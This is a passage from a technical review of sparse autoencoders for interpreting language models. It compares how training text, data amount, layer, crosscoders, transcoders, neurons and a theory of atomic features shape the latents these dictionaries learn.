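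A sparse dictionary can easily pass this test. Most pairs of latents are both inactive on many inputs, so they meet the upper limit automatically, and they usually meet the lower limit if one latent fires strongly without the other on even a single input. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that passes may still be far from the best one. Failures are more informative because they show, without any labels, that latents which were separate on the training text have become redundant on the new text. The usual scores can miss such problems, since the web dictionary for Qwen explained 75% of the variance on chat but still needed more than 32 latents to match one chat latent.

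### How much text an SAE needs

These comparisons all change the kind of text, but Ghosh and colleagues changed only the amount. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of about 80, loss recovered was already 0.979 after 5 million tokens, compared with 0.987 after 500 million.

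The latents themselves were far from stable. The table shows how many latents matched the same latent in the 500-million-token dictionary by both encoder and decoder, and how many of these also met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
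| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A match between two latents is weak evidence that they have the same meaning. In one matched pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the dictionary trained on less data fired on words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents fired on comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

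Paulo and Belrose found on another model that even two full runs can share as few as 30% of their latents by this rule, so 29% may not be far below what a full run would reach. However, the runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may have had the same initial values. In two of the three example pairs they describe, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. If the initial values were the same, the figures overstate how well the data alone determine the latents.

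The amount of training text therefore affects the quality of a dictionary more than it determines which view of the network the dictionary gives. A short run can give a good reconstruction, and someone who needs only that can save most of the compute. But latents that would change if training continued are not better suited to any question about the network, so too little data is a fault in a study of individual latents.

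More data didn't improve every score, however. In a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,536 latents, the absorption rate rose from 10% after 5 million tokens to 25% after 500 million. In Dorrell's theory, an optimal dictionary can't keep separate latents for dogs and Labradors, so training that comes closer to the optimum may produce more absorption.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that the choice of training activations affects the SAE. Instead of choosing activations at random, they repeatedly picked the one farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the chosen activations were on average 29% longer than usual. The resulting dictionaries had more accurate labels in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. Sparsity may explain part of this, because the BatchTopK dictionary above used only about 51 latents per token, instead of 80, when trained on these activations. Among the ReLU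 dictionaries trained on random samples, those with a lower L0 also had more accurate labels.

The Qwen experiment suggests that the kind of text can matter more than the amount. A dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on 400 million tokens of web text.

### Text that the model writes itself

If the corpus influences the latents this strongly, one option is to train the dictionary on text the network generates itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each of several models only a start-of-text token, had it generate roughly 100 million tokens, and trained TopK dictionaries on the result. They argue that SAEs learn "fake features", which misrepresent the model's activations, when they are trained on data that the model never saw in training or that is too complex for it. They also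 expected such data to make dictionaries less stable across seeds.

The test used Pythia models, which were not trained to follow instructions, and three collections of instructions as the foreign text. The table shows the share of latents whose decoder directions matched between two seeds.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
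| Written by the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text came first in both columns, but on the smaller model its lead over two of the instruction sets is negligible. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

In a second experiment with GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models, dictionaries trained on web text were usually more stable than those trained on the model's own text. This was true for all five models with the Pile and for four of the five with FineWeb. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest that web text is familiar to these models and more varied than the text they generate.

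Their evidence on fake features is also limited. They count a latent as fake if it fires on more than 10% of random token sequences, and training on the model's own text reduced the share of such latents in five of seven models. But firing often on nonsense doesn't show that a latent misrepresents anything. On Chakravartty's view, a network's response to nonsense is still a fact about the network, so a latent that describes this response can be accurate even if it doesn't help someone study ordinary text.

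The method has better support from classifiers, which were most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons when they used dictionaries trained on the model's own text. But models also have to read things they seldom write. Text that a chat model writes without a prompt may contain few harmful requests, for example, so a dictionary trained on it could also miss the refusal direction.

### A network that draws animals

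A harder objection is that an SAE may describe patterns in the data even when the text is familiar. Lucius Bushnaq gave an example in a comment on the published dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). His hypothetical network draws whatever animal you ask for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone.

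If you train an SAE on the later layers while people ask for many different animals, Bushnaq expects it to find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These latents would be easy to label and would reconstruct the activations well, but the drawing layers do no computation specific to giraffes. If you set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network will draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. A reader of the dictionary would not expect this, because it has no latent for unicorns.

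Commenters who replied accept that this can happen but doubt that it is typical of language models. One of them, nostalgebraist, points out that a language model has many tasks and uses few of them on any one input, while a dictionary has a limited number of latents. If there are 1,000 tasks, each with 50 variables and 1,000 common cases, a dictionary needs a million latents to represent every case separately but only 50,000 to represent every variable, so a dictionary of ordinary size may do better with the variables. This argument becomes weaker as dictionaries grow, and Gao and colleagues have trained one with 16 million latents.

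Sam Marks, another commenter, argues that training pushes a language model to learn most of the regularities in its text, because these regularities help it predict the next word. Clusters in the activations would then usually correspond to something the model has learned. As a check, Marks and two collaborators trained SAEs on a randomised Pythia-70M and found few readable latents. But Heap and colleagues later found that labels for latents from larger random networks scored well.

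Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* develops the objection by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve in the data. Even if the network doesn't use this relationship, the curve is still present in its activations, and an SAE may divide it into segments that play no part in the computation. Apollo Research proposes using information about what the network does with its activations, such as activity in several layers at once, gradients or the weights.

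More varied data can help in some of these cases. If people asked the drawing network for every combination of size, furriness and tail length, the activations would no longer cluster by animal. Dorrell's condition also allows a separate latent for each property when switching one property off leaves the range of the others unchanged. But the condition doesn't guarantee that training will find these latents, and an unlimited dictionary would still give each ray its own latent. A more direct test is to set the activations to a combination that the data never contained and see whether the drawing changes as the fifty variables predict.

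The objection also depends on a network using one set of variables throughout. One part of a language model might look up facts about elephants as a unit, while another part reads size in the same way for elephants, houses and economies. "Elephant" would then be a good description for the first part and "size" for the second. In Bushnaq's network, by contrast, "giraffe" is a correct summary of the requests but a wrong description of how the network draws.

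### A focus or a blind spot

The training corpus affects which text a dictionary describes well. The web and chat dictionaries for Qwen came from the same layer, but each described its own kind of text better. A researcher has good reason to train on chat when studying refusals, or on medical text when studying medical answers. Leaving out other material is then a deliberate choice of focus, since it leaves more latents for the relevant text.

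A dictionary can mislead users who draw conclusions beyond the corpus it was trained on. The dictionary trained on web text for Qwen had no single latent close to the refusal direction, even though the model did have such a direction. The maker of a dictionary often can't say what a corpus of 400 million tokens leaves out, so they have to test the dictionary on other text to find its limits.

Such tests work best when they include a direction found without the dictionary, as Kissane and colleagues did. A user can also apply Dorrell's condition to new text before relying on the latents there. Neither check helps much with dangers that nobody has anticipated, because the relevant inputs may be missing from both the training text and the tests. A narrow corpus is a poor choice for detecting such dangers, and even a broad one may contain too few of the relevant rare cases.

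Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely. They suggest either training a very wide dictionary on varied text or adapting an existing dictionary to a new domain with some further training. The first option has the problems of width, including absorption. The second takes less compute, but the user still has to know which domain to choose.

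## The layer and site

An SAE describes only the activations at the layer and site where it is trained. Moving it from layer 5 to layer 20, or from the residual stream to the MLP output, changes the vectors it has to reconstruct, even on the same text. Dictionaries from different sites may therefore not describe the same thing, as dictionaries of different widths can when they are trained on the same vectors.

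### Dictionaries throughout a model

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections let researchers compare sites because they cover whole models with one training method. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends the approach to Gemma 3.

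| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with SAEs at every layer and component | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Widths available at every layer | 16K and 65K (2B), 16K and 131K (9B) | 16K and 256K |
| Widest dictionaries | 1 million latents, for the residual stream at three layers per model | 1 million latents, for the residual stream at four layers per model |
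| Other designs | Transcoders for the 2B model | Transcoders for every model, crosscoders for four layers of each |

Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries in the middle of the network leave about the same share of variance unexplained at all three components. But when they put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the residual stream dictionaries harmed its predictions most. They suggest this is because the stream carries everything from earlier layers, while one MLP or attention output is a small part of it. If the stream has a squared length of 100 and the MLP output has one of 4, and each dictionary misses a fifth, the first introduces a squared error of 20 and the second 0.8. The greater harm therefore doesn't show that SAEs suit the residual stream less well than the other two components.

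The sites also differ in how the error changes with position in the text. In the middle layer of the 9B model, the error for attention outputs rises over roughly the first 100 tokens and then stays flat. For MLP outputs, it peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention does more once there is earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly handle local patterns such as short phrases.

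How well a dictionary reconstructs activations can depend more on the layer than on the component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K latents and an L0 near 100 at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the study's prompts, the share of residual stream variance that the dictionaries left unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Those prompts differ from the SAEs' training text, which may have raised the figures. Still, if the layer 22 dictionary has no latent for some property, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property there.

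### Two objects or one

Dictionaries for two different layers arguably describe different objects, because the model computes a different activation vector at each layer. If a dictionary for layer 15 has a latent for irony and one for layer 3 does not, the layer 3 dictionary has not necessarily missed anything, since the model may not have detected the irony by then. This differs from two views of the same activations, where one view can hide something that is present.

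Latents at different depths also respond to different things. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire very often in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. These latents mostly track the structure of the text in early layers, its meaning in middle layers, and the model's upcoming output in the last layers.

The argument for a single object is that layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. After layer L, the stream is

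x_L = x_{L−1} + a_L + m_L

where a_L is what the layer's attention adds and m_L is what its MLP adds. Suppose the stream after layer 10 contains 3 units of a direction for French text, and layer 11 adds nothing along that direction. The stream still contains 3 units after layer 11, so a good dictionary for either layer should have a latent for it.

This requires later layers to keep using the direction for the same purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested this by moving the outputs of single neurons to other layers, and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both arguments can be right about the same pair of layers, because some latents describe information the stream carries from one layer to the next, and others describe something the model has only just computed.

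### Matching latents across layers

To find out how many latents carry over, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched the residual stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B without running any text through the model:

1. For each latent, they divide the encoder row and offset by the latent's threshold θ, and multiply its decoder direction by θ.
2. They measure the squared distance between the weights of every latent at one layer and every latent at another.
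3. They choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

Step 1 doesn't change the SAE's output. For example, a latent with threshold θ = 2 that fires at strength 6 along a direction of length 1 becomes one with threshold 1 that fires at strength 3 along a direction of length 2. The step is useful because activations grow longer with depth and thresholds grow too, so the rescaled weights reflect a latent's typical size as well as its direction.

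A language model then judged whether the labels of paired latents meant the same thing. It made about 1,600 comparisons along 100 chains of latents, each spanning 16 layers. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the earliest layers, but the share that did began to rise after layer 10. When the researchers started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and was still substantial about five layers later.

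They attribute the failure in early layers mainly to uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values between 59 and 141, while those for layers 5 to 24 stay between 68 and 83. Matched latents gave better reconstructions when the dictionaries had more similar L0 values. But good matches were still scarce between layers 5 and 10, where L0 hardly varies, so sparsity can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which would make their labels hard to compare.

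In a second test, they skipped a layer by replacing each active latent with its partner in the next dictionary and rebuilding the activation from the partners. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well, so the test mostly shows that a single late layer doesn't change the stream much.

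Paulo and Belrose's warning about the shared seed of the Gemma Scope dictionaries applies here too. The seed could have made the dictionaries more alike, although it did not simply keep latents at the same positions in the list, since pairing them by position gave large errors. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at four layers of each model, so researchers can now compare the match rate between layers with the match rate between seeds.

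Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and asked where each latent comes from. For a latent in the residual stream after one layer, they found its highest cosine similarity to any latent in each of three other dictionaries: those for the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output.

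| Similarity to the previous stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Carried over and modified by this layer |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

They had to train their own attention dictionaries for this because Gemma Scope takes attention activations before the model projects them into the residual stream. In the 2B model, those activation vectors have 2,048 entries, while residual stream vectors have 2,304.

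They then checked which of a latent's matches were active on the same token. The latents' origins were most uncertain in layers 0 to 5. From layer 16 on, a growing share of latents had an active match only in the previous stream, and after layer 18 fewer appeared to come from the MLP. Both studies therefore found more continuity in the later layers.

Laptev and colleagues also subtracted a match's contribution from the earlier activation and checked whether the later latent still fired. Removing the closest match turned off the later latent more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest. Some of this effect is arithmetic, because the layer adds its output to the earlier activation, so whatever was subtracted stays missing unless the layer restores it. The experiment confirms that the two latents share a direction, but it is weaker evidence that the layer uses that direction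 in its computation.

Two layers can share a latent without representing the same thing about a given token. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Over many tokens, a typical latent fired at several layers, but on any one token it tended to fire at only one layer.

Under the same-object test, dictionaries from two layers describe different vectors, so both can be complete and correct even when they don't match. They come closer to describing the same thing when the layers are late and near each other, but only for the information that the residual stream carries between them. For other pairs of layers, switching from one to the other changes what is being studied.

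### One dictionary for several layers

A crosscoder avoids the need to match dictionaries afterwards. Its maker joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and trains a single dictionary on it. Each latent has one strength but a separate direction for each layer, so the rebuilt activation at layer l is

x̂⁽ˡ⁾ = c⁽ˡ⁾ + f₁d₁⁽ˡ⁾ + f₂d₂⁽ˡ⁾ + …

If a latent matters only at layer 12, its directions for the other layers can shrink to almost zero. The Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders cover layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. They are "weakly causal", meaning that each latent's encoder takes its input from one layer and its decoder can reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Without this rule, a latent could use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one.

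McDougall and colleagues initialized their crosscoders with latents they had already trained on single layers. Many of these latents were redundant at first because dictionaries for different layers contained more or less the same concepts, which is further evidence that layers share content. To remove the redundancy, they went through the layers in order and excluded later latents that closely resembled one they had already chosen. The latents stayed fairly close to their initial directions during training, which McDougall and colleagues take as a sign that single-layer latents are a good approximation of what a crosscoder needs. The initialization itself may explain part of that closeness, as it did for archetypal SAEs.

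Two crosscoders trained on the same four layers pass the same-object test because both describe the same joined vector. This doesn't prove that each latent follows one property through the network. Suppose the model detects a question mark at layer 9 and, whenever it does, prepares an answer at layer 17. One latent with a direction for each layer can describe both events, which would otherwise take two active latents. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the single latent, just as it favours one for "red circle". A latent that spans several layers shows that certain activations occur together, but a researcher needs another test to show that they represent the same thing.

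### From a state to a computation

A transcoder changes the object more radically. It has the same parts as an SAE, but its input is the vector x that enters an MLP and its target is the vector y that comes out. Its loss contains

‖y − ŷ(x)‖²

instead of ‖x − x̂‖². The encoder row of a latent therefore describes what the MLP responds to, and its decoder direction describes what the MLP adds as a result. An SAE on the MLP output describes only the result. Transcoders are useful for tracing a computation through several layers, because if you hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another in a later layer is linear.

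Lieberum et al. found that transcoders for Gemma 2 2B harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum et al. list several possible reasons, including errors in either implementation and transcoders working less well on larger or more modern models. The comparison is also uneven because the SAE receives the MLP's output and only has to compress it, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input. A higher error is acceptable if you want to know how the MLP produces its output.

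McDougall and colleagues reduced this error by adding a matrix that passes x straight to the output, so the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's behavior. For the two smallest Gemma 3 models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all the MLPs together. On an example prompt, the cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction.

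A transcoder and an SAE at the same MLP both aim to reconstruct its output vector, y, so they describe the same object in that sense, and their errors in y can be compared. But only the transcoder can be used to study how y depends on the MLP's input, because the SAE never receives that input.

### Steering at different layers

The choice of layer also affects how well a latent can be used to control the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using one public dictionary of about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the model behave chaotically, and in late layers to have little effect. They report this as a qualitative finding and did not measure it systematically.

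A plausible reason is that an early change still has to pass through many layers, while a late change leaves the model few layers in which to use it. Laptev and colleagues found that the best layer also depends on how strong the intervention is. When they suppressed the topic of science in Gemma 2 2B, stronger interventions worked best at earlier layers. Spreading the change over several layers worked better than changing only one.

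Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents whose labels mention coffee across the model's 32 layers. Three of them, at layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee", but they fired on different parts of a passage about coffee and had different effects when used for steering. The one at layer 29 responds to the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

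They conclude that labels don't reliably describe what latents do, and add that crosscoders wouldn't solve this, because two latents could still share a label and behave differently. Their result also weakens the label test that Balagansky and colleagues used, since a judge would have counted these three latents as the same. The result doesn't show that any of the three dictionaries is wrong. A latent for the token "coff" could accurately describe layer 29, where the model is close to choosing its next token, in which case only the label would be wrong.

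### The MLP's own neurons

The MLP already contains a dictionary that nobody had to train. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The MLP's contribution is therefore

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary seed to vary. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to interpret one at a time.

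Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if you count positive and negative activations separately. On this view, an SAE replaces units that the network uses with units from a second model.

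Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the topic is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the topic is who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron appears to mix unrelated topics, but it adds the same name in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

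Neurons are less convincing as a short description of a model's activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token raised the loss of a 35-billion-parameter model by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that, for the same rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token grew about twentyfold. Reading every important neuron therefore becomes harder as models grow, even if each neuron is clear.

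An MLP's neurons and the latents of an SAE trained on its output pass the same-object test as descriptions of that output. You can compute the latents exactly from the neurons by adding up the neurons' contributions and running the SAE's encoder on the sum. You generally can't recover the neurons' activations from the latents, because an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as its output has dimensions, so different patterns of neuron activations can produce the same output. By the translation test, the neurons are the richer description and the latents are a summary of them.

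An SAE on the MLP's output can still be useful as a summary of the neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. A single latent that combined those neurons' contributions would be easier to find and monitor than the neurons, but whether an SAE learns such a latent depends on its other settings. For explaining how the MLP produces its output, however, an SAE on that output has no clear advantage over the neurons, and a transcoder is worth its reconstruction error only if it is easier to read than they are. The neurons can't replace a dictionary of the whole residual stream, because the stream also contains the token's initial vector and everything that attention has added.

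## Nine widths and five training sets in two embedding models

Width, training text and L0 all change a dictionary, and most of the experiments so far varied one of them at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer one explanation for all three. They suppose that a network builds its activations from a single fixed list of features. A dictionary's width then determines how far down the list it reaches, and its training text determines the order of the list. Its L0 has to suit the network, or the dictionary may not recover the features at all. If they are right, dictionaries with different widths or training texts can all be correct but incomplete, while a dictionary with an unsuitable L0 is worse.

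### One list of features

The theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes that every activation f(x) is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

where A is a matrix whose M columns are the directions of the network's features, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough. For some constant γ above zero, every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries has to satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. Two different descriptions with K features each can then never give the same activation, because the difference between them would have at most 2K nonzero entries and a length of zero.

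*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that some condition of this kind is necessary, because a dictionary could otherwise fit the data well without determining which latents describe an activation. But the condition also excludes cases that may occur in real networks. In the crowded plane from the experiments on seeds, 20 features shared two dimensions, and any three directions in a plane have a combination that adds up to zero.

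From these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that only the network's own features can describe its activations exactly with at most M latents and at most K active at once. The proof requires every set of K features to occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Any dictionary that describes all the activations exactly then needs at least K active latents on some inputs. If it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K. If it has M latents and never uses more than K at once, its latents are the network's features, possibly in a different order. The older theorem that Song and colleagues rely on covers only this last case.

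In the coloured shapes example, the nine combinations need one active latent where the six properties need two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "red" and "circle" always have the same strength there. If their strengths varied separately, the activations for red circles would fill a two-dimensional region, and a single latent can only represent points along one line. Peng and colleagues verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean, so a critic would have to dispute their assumptions.

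### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably much shorter than the list of features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features after the m-th. A dictionary of m latents then recovers every feature for which

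pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs.

T(m) appears because it limits the error. A dictionary made of the m most common features would have an average error of at most K × T(m), so a trained dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible must also have a small error. It can't misrepresent a feature that is much more common than all the features beyond the m-th combined, because that would add more error than this limit allows.

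To see how the proof isolates a single feature, suppose K is 2 and a dictionary accurately rebuilds inputs about dogs on beaches and dogs in snow. The directions for "dog" and "beach" span a plane, so two latents must span nearly the same plane, and the same holds for "dog" and "snow". The two planes share only the "dog" direction, so the latent that belongs to both pairs must point along it. This works only if dogs sometimes appear without beaches, so the theorem requires every feature to occur often enough without each of the others.

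The three settings enter the formula in different places:

| Setting | Its role in the theory | Expected effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Width, m | Determines T(m), the total frequency of the features left over | A wider dictionary keeps the common features and adds rarer ones |
| Training text | Determines every pᵢ, and so the order of the list | Two dictionaries share the features that are common in both texts |
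| Number of active latents, k | Has to equal K | With any other value, the theorem gives no guarantee |

The training text does slightly more than order the list, however, because it also determines whether features occur separately, as the theorem requires.

### How many features the theorem covers

Suppose that the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−1.6. T(m) is then roughly proportional to m^−0.6, so the condition holds for values of i up to a constant times

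m^(0.6/1.6) = m^0.375

Up to the constant, this is about 23 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and about 83 for one of 131,072. With a dictionary 32 times as wide, the guarantee covers fewer than four times as many features.

The constant C makes even these figures too generous. With K = 32, the published proof gives a C with more than 3,000 digits, so no real dictionary could meet the condition. The proof requires only that C not depend on the dictionary's size. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some common features to persist through every increase in width, but no usable estimate of how many.

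Peng and colleagues therefore also simulated activations in 512 dimensions from 4,096 artificial features, with eight present on each input and an exponent of 1.6 in the rule for choosing them. When the dictionaries also used eight latents per input, 94–96% of the latents in a narrower dictionary had a partner with nearly the same firing pattern in every wider dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports a compatible result from other toy models. It tests whether the latents that fire for two features together are the same ones that fire for each feature alone. Dictionaries usually began to pass this test when their width approached the number of true features, but with 5,000 features some narrower dictionaries passed reliably.

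### The same latents in wider dictionaries

Peng and colleagues ran their main experiments on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search system can compare texts. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces 3,072 numbers per text, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces 4,096. They collected about 90 million vectors from each model, mostly for questions, answers and reference passages. They then trained TopK dictionaries at nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. They set k to 32 in the four narrowest dictionaries, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two widest.

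A latent counted as persistent if it had a match in every wider dictionary, using one-to-one pairing and the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted through all five wider dictionaries. These figures should have been much lower if widening a dictionary usually split its latents into narrower ones.

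This is consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that 43% of latents were new when a GPT-2 dictionary doubled in width. They counted latents in the wider dictionary, where the theory implies that about half should be new, while Peng and colleagues counted latents in the narrower one.

Fewer latents persisted when they had to fire alike, with a correlation of at least 0.7 between their strengths: 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents. These may be underestimates, because Peng and colleagues compared each latent with only a shortlist of candidates. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when a network's output depends linearly on the activation, the effects of two latents can't be more similar than their firing is. Two latents with matching directions may therefore have different effects, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many latents match in both direction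 and firing.

### Persistence compared with a new seed

A latent may lack a match in a wider dictionary only because that dictionary started from different random values. Peng and colleagues checked this for Gemini by training a second dictionary with a new seed at three of the widths.

| Width | k | Matched in one dictionary of the same width with a new seed | Matched in every wider dictionary | Number of wider dictionaries |
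|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

At 4,096 latents, 27.4% did not persist, but 13.0% had no match even when only the seed changed, so chance could explain about half of the loss. At 32,768 latents, chance could explain nearly all of the loss, while at 512 most of it must have another cause.

The two columns aren't directly comparable. A persistent latent needs a match in several dictionaries, each with its own random start, while the seed test requires only one, which makes persistence look worse than it should. But a dictionary of 131,072 latents offers many more possible matches than one of 4,096, which makes persistence look better. A fairer baseline would match each latent against five further runs at its own width, but the researchers trained only one such run.

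The link between frequency and persistence is also weak evidence for the theory. The theory predicts that common latents persist more often than rare ones, and they do. For widths from 16,384 to 65,536, if you pick one persistent latent and one that doesn't persist, the persistent one is more common about 80–92% of the time. But Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 when they changed only the seed: stable latents fired more than twice as often as unstable ones. Any training method that learns common patterns more reliably than rare ones would produce both results, whether or not a fixed list of features exists.

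A comparison with clustering has a similar problem. Peng and colleagues found that groups became steadily smaller as they increased the number of clusters in k-means, which assigns each text to exactly one group. Wider SAEs kept about as many common latents as narrow ones and added rare ones. This difference fits the theory, but k-means groups have to shrink on average because they divide up a fixed number of texts. An SAE can assign each text to many latents, and these SAEs assigned more latents per text as they grew wider.

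### Whether the right k changes with width

Because k rose with width, Peng and colleagues also retrained three of each model's narrower dictionaries with k = 128, the value they had used for the widest. This table shows the share of latents that persisted.

| Width | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
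| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six cases. Changing k also changed the dictionary more than changing the seed did. At 4,096 latents, the two Gemini dictionaries with different values of k shared 72.0% of their latents, compared with 87.0% for two with different seeds.

This result doesn't fit well with the theorem, in which the correct k is K at every width, but it fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, in which a narrower dictionary needed a lower L0. Peng and colleagues say it supports the common practice of raising k as dictionaries grow. But better agreement at k = 32 doesn't prove that 32 is correct, since a low L0 can push different dictionaries towards the same mixtures of features.

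The theory is hard to refute without an independent way to determine the right k, because a defender can say that k was wrong whenever few latents persist. Measures such as the average cosine between latents could help if researchers used them to choose k before counting matches.

### Five training sets

To test the effect of the training data, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents with k = 64 on five sets of text. One was the full collection. Two came from dividing most of it into sources that use Wikipedia and sources that don't, and two from dividing the same sources at random. Depending on which two sets were compared, 26–59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in the other.

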